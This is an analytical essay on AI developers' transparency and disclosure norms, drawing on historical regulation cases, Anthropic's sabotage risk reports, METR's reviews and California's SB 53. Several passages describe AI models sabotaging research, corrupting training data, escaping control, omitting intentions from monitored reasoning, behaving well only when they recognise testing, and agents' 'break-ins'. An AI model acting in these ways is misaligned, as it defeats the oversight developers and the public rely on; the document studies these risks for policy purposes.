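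Smoking declined despite the weak label, from about 42 per cent of American adults in 1965 to about 11 per cent now. Cities and states raised tobacco taxes and banned smoking in restaurants and offices, which the federal labelling laws left them free to do. A narrow preemption clause does less damage, so the exact list of what states may not do matters as much as the strength of the national rule.

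Under the 2016 chemicals reform, states also generally cannot regulate a chemical differently once the EPA has issued a final rule on it. This preemption is a fair trade if the national rule is good, but it removes one of the pressures that produced the reform. State laws had helped create the demand for reform, since manufacturers disliked dealing with many different systems.

### Small departures come to seem normal

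A standard can also weaken without anyone rewriting it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called the process the normalisation of deviance.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The original design assumed that hot gas would not reach them, but engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and classed the risk as acceptable. When erosion appeared again, they compared it with the earlier damage instead of with the original design. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay. Managers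 wanted proof that a launch would be unsafe, although the rule had once required proof that it was safe.

Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly, contrary to the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with lives. Engineers had reported the erosion in formal reviews before launch. NASA therefore had a form of disclosure, but the people reading the reports had gradually changed what they counted as a warning. The habit continued after the first disaster, and in 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after staff had come, over years, to accept pieces of foam breaking off the fuel tank.

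Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to the same drift. They describe four causes:

- Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to slow down have to prove their case.
- A run of releases without disaster looks like evidence that the tests are good enough.
- Safety staff, product staff and managers work separately, so warnings may not reach the people who decide.
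- Outside overseers come to depend on the company they oversee, as the FAA did when Boeing employees did much of its safety analysis for the 737 MAX.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that all ended badly (Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island), and they admit that these cases cannot show how often drift leads to disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, but researchers who look for normalised deviance tend to study places where they expect to find it. They have no internal records from an AI developer comparable to the NASA documents that Vaughan used. They rely instead on the public departures of safety researchers and on changes to published safety policies, and they concede that both are also consistent with companies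 learning as they go.

The comparison is also weak on oversight. The FAA's independence eroded over decades, but AI developers have never had a strong regulator whose independence could erode. Similarly, people can only deviate from a standard that exists, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that in a young field the weak practice may become the standard. This is a good argument for writing expectations down early, because nobody can measure drift without a fixed starting point.

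The break-ins of 2026 are ambiguous evidence. Anthropic first explained them much as NASA's engineers had explained each new case of erosion, by fitting them into a familiar category. But Anthropic corrected its account within two months, whereas the engineers had more than four years of warnings and did not change their minds in time.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a test of whether developers are learning or drifting. Their safety policies should change after new evidence about risk if they are learning, and loosen after a rival's release or some other competitive event if they are drifting. Anyone with dated copies of the policies could run this test, though a company that faced new evidence and a competitive event at the same time would be hard to classify.

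### Steamboats: a weak law replaced

The history of American steamboats is more encouraging, though change came only after many deaths. High-pressure boilers made river travel fast and cheap, but they often exploded. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why. By 1836 the institute had reported on the causes and drafted a law to deal with them. In April 1838 the Moselle blew up at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and that July Congress passed a much weaker law than the institute had proposed.

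The 1838 law required an inspection of each boat's boilers every six months and its hull every year. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, and the boat's owner paid them five dollars for each inspection. The law set no method for testing a boiler and no standard for failing one. It required owners to employ skilled engineers but did not define skill. If a boiler burst, a court was to presume the owner negligent, but that did not help inspectors prevent explosions.

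The explosions continued, with about 70 of them killing some 625 people between 1841 and 1848. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions since 1816, with 2,562 deaths. More disasters followed in the next few years, and in August 1852 Congress passed a second law that was specific where the first had been vague:

| | 1838 law | 1852 law |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler test | None specified | Yearly, with water at one and a half times the working pressure |
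| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch |
| Engineers and pilots | Engineers had to be "skilled" | Engineers and pilots needed licences, which inspectors could revoke |
| Inspectors | Paid by the owner for each inspection | Salaried, under nine regional supervisors |
| Changing the rules | Only Congress | The supervisors met every year to compare results and set detailed rules |

By one count, steamboat explosions killed more than 1,100 people from 1848 to 1852, and about 220 from 1854 to 1858. The law probably deserves much of the credit, but not all of it. Congress acted after some unusually bad years, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, and railways were beginning to take passengers from the rivers. The new system also exempted freight boats, ferries and tugs until 1871, and it did not keep every unsafe passenger steamer off the rivers. In 1865 the Sultana,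 carrying several times its legal load of passengers and running on a hastily patched boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people.

The weak steamboat law of 1838 did not stop Congress from passing a better one, perhaps because nobody gained much from keeping it. Many steamboat owners disliked the cost of stricter rules, but the old inspections gave them no protection in court. Tobacco companies had a stronger reason to defend their warning label because it helped them win lawsuits.

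The 14 years between the two laws, however, did not produce useful learning. The Franklin Institute had recommended testing boilers with water pressure before Congress passed the first law. That weak law may even have delayed the second by letting legislators feel they had dealt with the problem. Nobody can tell whether Congress would have acted sooner without it.

### Asilomar: strict rules that scientists loosened

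Genetic engineering began with a rule that was probably too strict. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried about accidentally making a new germ, especially since the usual host, the bacterium *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

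They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment:

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Restricted access, warning signs and care to avoid airborne droplets |
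| P3 | Safety cabinets, and lower air pressure than outside so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets and a shower on the way out, as for the deadliest germs |

The guidelines added a scale of biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. An EK2 strain had to be so weak that no more than about one cell in 100 million would survive in nature, and for EK3, tests in animals or people had to confirm that weakness. Inserting random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. The guidelines banned some experiments, such as cloning the genes for deadly toxins.

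The director of the NIH could change the guidelines without going to Congress. A standing committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, met regularly, considered new evidence and recommended changes. Universities that broke the guidelines could lose their NIH funding. The NIH could not enforce the guidelines against companies that took no NIH funding, although most of them said they would comply.

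In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, whatever scientists put into it. The same year, biologists found that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a stray human gene would rarely work in a bacterium. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, in a P4 laboratory, and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected, and even injected bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

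The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, when most work with the standard *E. coli* strain moved down to P1. By 1982 no type of experiment was banned outright. In the decades since, nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research, which supports the main judgement.

The Asilomar process had serious critics. Its organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which kept the discussion manageable but reduced a broad public question to one of laboratory safety. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then secretly starting a large programme to make them with genetic engineering. American laboratory guidelines could not have stopped that programme, but a wider meeting might at least have made governments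 pay attention sooner.

The historian Susan Wright argues that commercial and scientific competition drove the loosening as much as evidence did, and that the committee relaxed some rules before anyone had properly tested the risks. The NIH was also judging the safety of work it funded. In 1978 its parent department enlarged the committee and added more people from outside science. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already gone further in 1976, when it suspended the riskier work at Harvard and MIT. A board of local residents spent months questioning experts, then let the research go ahead with some extra precautions. This suggests that outsiders could have handled the subject from the start.

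### What kept a norm open to revision

Set side by side, the rules differ in who could change them, what information they produced, and who wanted to keep them:

| Rule | Who could change it, and when | Information it produced | Who gained by keeping it | Time to a major change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | Congress, at no set date | Little | Hardly anyone | 14 years |
| Cigarette warnings, 1965 | Congress, with one clause expiring in 1969 | Little | Tobacco companies | 4 years |
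| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | NIH director, advised by a standing committee | Safety research alongside the rules | Hardly anyone | About 2½ years |
| Chemicals, 1976 | Congress, at no set date | Little on older chemicals | Makers of older chemicals | 40 years |
| Cigarette warnings, 1985 | Congress, at no set date | Little | Tobacco companies | None on packs after 41 years |

Rules changed fastest where an official could amend them and had new evidence to act on. The NIH loosened its biology guidelines over six years, but that is little evidence of how easily it could have tightened them. The scientists who had to follow the guidelines asked for most of the changes, and hardly anyone outside the laboratories was organised to resist. If the first version had been too lax, the same committee might have heard few complaints until something went wrong.

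The cigarette warnings allow the closest comparison, because the industry and the legislature stayed the same. Congress strengthened the warning after four years, when an expiry date was approaching. It took another 15 years to pass the next set, which it did without a deadline, and the courts have blocked the replacement it ordered in 2009. Attitudes to smoking and the membership of Congress changed over that time, so the expiry date is not the only possible reason for the difference. Still, Congress probably would not have returned to the subject in 1969 if nothing had been about to lapse.

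The information a rule produces matters mainly when someone has to act on it. The NIH's committee could use an experiment's results to set a new containment level within a year or so. Congress had a strong case for acting after the 1848 count of steamboat deaths, but still waited nearly four years. Under the chemicals law, the EPA could not even get information without first showing why it was needed.

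Five rules are too few to show how much each feature contributes, and the features tend to occur together. A legislature willing to set up an expert committee may also be more willing to listen to it. The steamboat law had almost none of these features, but many deaths still led to its replacement.

When a disclosure norm starts out too weak, it matters which part expires. The clause that lapsed in 1969 had protected tobacco companies from stronger rules, so any delay in Congress helped the regulators. If the duty to print a warning had lapsed instead, the companies could have got rid of it by stalling. An AI law that temporarily stops states from requiring more disclosure could follow the same pattern, so that developers' duty to disclose continues but the limit on the states expires unless Congress renews it.

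## What AI developers have disclosed without being forced

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenAI tried to start a disclosure norm in February 2019, when its models could do little harm. It had trained GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, and worried that people would use such models to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a paper and the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). It withheld the three larger versions, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters, as well as the training data and training code. OpenAI called this an experiment. It was not sure the decision was right for GPT-2, but expected that researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, and promised to review the policy in six months.

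Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech, accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2, spreading fear and stopping others from reproducing the work. She had a point, since outsiders could not test whether the model was dangerous without running it. That May, a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI reported that the best detector of fake articles written by Grover, a similar model they had built, was Grover itself. Keeping such a model private could therefore leave defenders worse off. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, supported OpenAI's norm. He had tried to build a copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but decided not to.

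OpenAI released the larger versions in May, August and November. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's articles 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, so the last stage of the delay probably achieved little. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy, which took about $50,000 worth of computing to train.

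The GPT-2 experiment took few resources, and being wrong in either direction would have done little harm. OpenAI went on withholding its later models. From 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 while keeping the model on its own computers. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition as well as safety. The report gave this explanation in one sentence, whereas OpenAI had spent nine months explaining and reviewing its caution over GPT-2. An early norm can evidently last even when the reason for it changes, especially if the new reason suits the company. OpenAI did publish a long system card with GPT-4, and most of its rivals now publish system cards too.

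### Scoring what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of voluntary disclosure. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere list 100 pieces of information that a company could publish about its main model, such as how much computing power was used to train it or whether outsiders tested it for dangers. They give a point for each item the company adequately discloses. Companies see their draft scores and can dispute them or publish more information.

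The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. People often cite this fall as proof that AI companies are becoming more secretive, but most of it comes from a change in which companies took part. Five companies and projects that had averaged 63 in 2024 dropped out. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The nine companies in both editions fell by only six points on average, from 55 to 49:

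| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

Even those six points may partly reflect a change in what was measured, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators in 2025. Twelve now cover how companies acquire training data, for example, and several of those call for the top five sources of a given kind. In 2024 every company wrote its own report for the index, and on average each published something new on about 17 of the 100 items. Anthropic and Mistral did not write one in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Much of the improvement in 2024 therefore came from the researchers asking companies for reports and publishing them, and a company could easily stop writing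 one.

Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta had the highest score of any company in 2023, and the new indicators are unlikely to explain all of its later fall, since Amazon, Anthropic and Google were scored on the same ones and lost six points at most.

The index only loosely measures how much companies disclose about danger. Thirty-four of its 100 points concern what goes into a model, such as data and electricity, and IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, does not train the most capable models. The findings on testing are more relevant. Companies publish many test results but seldom enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions, so a reader of a system card cannot tell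 how much of a score comes from memorization. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

### Anthropic's practice report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a risk report that its safety framework did not yet require. Once a model passed a certain level of ability, the framework would require the company to explain why the risk from the model's own misbehaviour was acceptable. No model had reached that level, but *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial version, written to discover the difficulties in advance.

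They asked whether Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they started, might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They called this sabotage, and considered nine routes to it, such as hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models and escaping from the company's control. Their argument rested mainly on three claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
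- It could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the nonprofit checked Anthropic's report. METR had an unredacted draft from 20 August and sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might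 not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

There is no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead METR. Anthropic had made a mistake on a point its argument depended on, and would probably have published the mistake without a sceptical reader. This correction is better evidence for the value of outside review than METR's agreement with the conclusion.

METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing anything down. It might also recognise when it was being tested. In either case, its good behaviour under observation would be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR agreed that the risk was low and thought these problems unlikely to matter, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, but that reason weakens as new models become more capable.

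In its review, METR managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers, and it conceded that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to manipulate the process. Anthropic also had the right to vet METR's text before publication, although it made no changes.

According to Bowman and colleagues, the exercise led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage might happen, and supported changes in training to make models' written reasoning reflect more faithfully what they are doing. METR had also advised Anthropic to do more to gather and document incidents, because a company's statement that it has found nothing worrying is only as reliable as its search. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins happened the following January, and the company did not start finding them until July.

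The report took so long that Anthropic had released newer models by the time it came out, and it covered those only briefly. In a practice run, doing the work properly is worth the delay.

### The reports of 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report, in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody has before a release.

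The same month, Anthropic published a broader risk report, in which it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It thought the report did not support the conclusion, because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any redactions, but much of the evidence behind the report was not public, so readers could not fully check it.

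In August Anthropic published a second report, 186 pages long. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also volunteered that its safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, which suggests that it cared about more than its image.

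Anthropic was less forthcoming about how much AI was speeding up its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been true, but it hid how close Anthropic's estimate was to two. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

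The difference mattered because, under Anthropic's framework, such a speed-up was an early warning. The nonprofit METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the warning threshold already.

On the same day, METR published its own investigation. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic had given it test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

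The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. A year earlier, the redactions were small, and METR thought them reasonable on balance. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the new redactions. According to ETV Bharat, he accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check and said the company was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

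METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. This safeguard is valuable because readers at least know that something important is missing. The review may also have had some effect. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

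Readers still have to trust METR on many points. The nonprofit relies on donations and does not accept payment from the companies it reviews, but they do give it access and free use of their models. METR needs these companies to invite it back, which gives it a reason to go easy on them. Its criticism of the February and August reports suggests that it has not been too lenient so far.

### Risk reports versus safety cases

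Anthropic called its 2025 document a risk report because it described the danger as it stood and did not claim to have met a set standard of safety. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks this is the right choice for disclosure in general. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that people writing a safety case have the job of showing that the model is safe, and that their employer would probably release it even if they failed. He thinks they will therefore tend to look for reassuring evidence and stop when they have enough.

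Greenblatt would instead have companies gather in a report everything an outsider would need to estimate the danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. He thinks the report need not give an overall verdict, because experts disagree so much about the risks that a good collection of evidence is worth more than the company's opinion of it. Independent reviewers would see the full text and say publicly whether the redactions hid anything important.

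One objection to risk reports is that they require too little of developers. On this view, a company that wants to build something dangerous should have to make a safety case, showing that the product is safe, as drug companies have had to do since 1938. The difference between the two matters most when evidence is scarce and the company controls it. Suppose a developer has barely looked for signs that its model is deceptive. In a risk report, it would truthfully state that there is no strong evidence of deception, and many readers would take that as permission to continue. In a safety case, it would have to admit that it cannot show the model is honest.

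Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. But he expects that demanding safety cases would produce bad ones, and he doubts that anyone would stop a company because its argument was unconvincing, though they might if there were clear evidence of danger. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where reviewers could challenge it. He also wants developers to say openly when they can no longer make a convincing one.

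He is probably right as long as nobody can refuse permission to release a model. Requiring proof worked for medicines because the FDA could keep an unproven drug off the market. A developer that publishes a poor safety case on its own website loses very little. If a regulator gained the power to block a model, the objection would be much stronger.

Calling a document a risk report does not remove the temptation to reassure, however. Anthropic counted silence as a "no" in its February survey and described a factor of nearly two as less than two in its August report. Both appeared in risk reports and made the company look safer. Reviewers with access to the underlying figures caught them, so outside review seems to matter more than the type of document.

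### When a report should fall due

Greenblatt also argues against tying disclosure to a model's release, although that is the easiest trigger to use because developers already publish system cards then. Release is a company's busiest time. If a report can delay a launch, managers will press for it to be finished, and the same few safety researchers will drop more useful work and write it badly. The pilot report is consistent with this argument, since METR spent more than two months reviewing it and the correction about written reasoning came only after a second round of questions.

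He also objects that release is the wrong moment to worry about. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before customers see it, and thieves could steal it during that time. Some models never reach customers. A rule that applies only at release may also lead people inside the company to assume that a model is harmless until then.

Greenblatt would prefer a report every quarter, or within about a month of a release. Developers would also have to report on any internal model that was well ahead of their released models and that they had used for longer than a set period. They could delay publication by a few months to protect their plans. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction, since its February and August reports covered its models together.

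However, a quarterly report can arrive after a new model has already become dangerous. Greenblatt accepts this as long as safeguards are always good enough for the models a company might train in the next six months or so. That condition gets harder to meet as research speeds up. Suppose a company's safeguards would cover six months of progress at last year's pace. If the pace doubled, they would cover only three months, and a company that reported every six months would spend half its time beyond what its last report had covered. METR estimates that Anthropic is roughly in this situation. Greenblatt's answer is to report more often as progress accelerates.

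Reporting before any internal use would close the gap, but it would make the rush worse, and companies would resist describing models their rivals had not heard of. Strict checks before release might encourage a developer to keep its best models private. Auditors could also review a company's rules about when it tests and what it discloses, then check whether it follows them. This would depend less on any one date, though an auditor could easily end up certifying paperwork, as American judges did with grievance procedures.

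Greenblatt may undervalue one advantage of tying disclosure to a release. The company wants something at that moment, which gives customers, journalists and regulators some leverage over it. Medical editors got companies to register their trials by making registration a condition of publication, which the companies wanted. Quarterly reports come with no such leverage unless a law or contract provides it. Publishing a short card at release and a fuller report every quarter would keep most of the benefits of both.

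### A shared measure of progress

In late 2026 OpenAI published figures that AI companies normally treat as trade secrets. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the company's pretraining loss for successive models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next, take the logarithm, and change the sign. The loss is the average over the whole text:

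*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(actual next token)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 per cent and then to 47 per cent.

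Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, measured by the loss and other figures, and not train beyond it until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He expects another jump in abilities as the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but says he doesn't know what those abilities will be. Such a limit would be a more useful trigger than a release date, because a developer could measure the loss before anyone used the model and would have to show it had reached the milestone before continuing.

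The loss has several faults as a common measure, most of which Pachocki admits. OpenAI measured it on its own private code, so no rival can run the same test. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, they will report losses per token of 0.90 and 1.13. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix that, and an independent body could test everybody's models on a text it keeps secret.

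A harder problem is that the loss misses everything that happens after pretraining. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an essay in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that time developers taught models to reason at length before answering, which made them much more capable. A limit based on loss alone would have captured almost none of this gain. It would also give developers a reason to put their effort into the later stages of training. The essay mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

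Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that other companies' figures were not available when OpenAI published its own. The main alternative to measuring a model's loss is to measure the computing power used to train it. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in thezvi, reports that METR was confident Anthropic's speed-up did not come from a faster increase in that computing power. This counts against limits based on computing power alone. It is a weaker argument against limits based on loss, because loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when training uses more computing power.

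Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite choices about similar information within weeks of each other. METR had seen Anthropic's pretraining data, but Anthropic would not let it publish what was driving the speed-up. OpenAI acknowledged that its figures would help competitors see where it stood, but published them because it thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The two choices are partly consistent, since a loss figure shows how far a company has got without explaining how. Still, OpenAI's disclosure shows that developers can publish more about their pace of progress than most have been willing to.

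### Did the norms strengthen or decay?

Selected outsiders can now see much more than they could in 2019. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. According to METR's *Updates*, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and later did the same at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee, finding new weaknesses both times.

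Developers have also started to publish figures about their own operations. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Its monitors had blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions by its agents, or about one in 47,000. In one week of July, it used 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development on safety. That figure is unflattering, and a single week chosen by the company proves little, but rivals now have a figure to match or explain.

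However, the public lost access to evidence on how fast AI is improving itself, which METR and Anthropic both consider among the most important questions. The redactions may have grown mainly because the subject changed, rather than because Anthropic became more secretive as the stakes rose. The pilot report was about whether a model might misbehave, and a rival gains little from reading that. The November assessment was about what makes research go faster, which a rival would very much like to know, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Even in February, Anthropic had kept much of its evidence on automated research out of its report.

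Voluntary norms will become less reliable as AI does more of the research, because the facts that matter most for safety are increasingly the ones worth most to competitors. Companies will keep disclosing evidence of misbehaviour, at least when outsiders are likely to discover it anyway, but will be slower to disclose how fast they are progressing. OpenAI's loss figures are the main exception.

The evidence also comes disproportionately from Anthropic, the company that has published the most about its own risks, so it is a much weaker guide to what a reluctant developer would do. Meta's score on the transparency index fell by almost half in a year, and both Meta and Google confirmed their models' break-ins only after newspapers had learned of them. Not all of this disclosure was purely voluntary either, since companies knew that legal requirements to publish were coming.

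The disclosures improved with practice. METR's questions led Anthropic to find an error in its first report, and by 2026 METR was checking survey answers and comparing the public versions of reports with the private ones. But the practice was not binding. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, another essay in thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections of the report that autumn because Anthropic agreed to let it.

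## What the first AI transparency laws fix in place

No American law required an AI developer to publish a system card or a safety framework until California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The act made compulsory several things the leading developers were already doing, so weaknesses in their 2025 practices may now be part of the law.

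### How SB 53 works

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties fall on large developers:

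- They must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they test for catastrophic risks, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage the risks of using models internally. They must then follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.
- When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card with this information is enough.
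- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.
- They must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. They also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

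The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this clause.

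### Making current practice the minimum

SB 53's opening findings state that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic made a similar case when it endorsed the bill in September 2025. The company would have preferred a federal law, but thought AI would keep advancing while Washington worked toward agreement, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Anthropic also liked that the bill required disclosure instead of prescribing technical methods.

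A legal minimum based on current practice requires little change from the leading companies, which makes it easier to pass, and it stops them from quietly giving up the practice when competition gets harder. SB 53 mostly requires what those companies already did. The incident reports, the summaries about internal use, and the penalty for breaking their own rules are new for them, while all of the requirements are new for a developer that had published little.

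The main criticism is that nobody has to check what the companies write. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors from 2030, but the legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The enacted law requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but a developer could comply by describing very little. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years, but the law doesn't assign anyone to compare the two versions.

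### The first test: GPT-5.3-Codex

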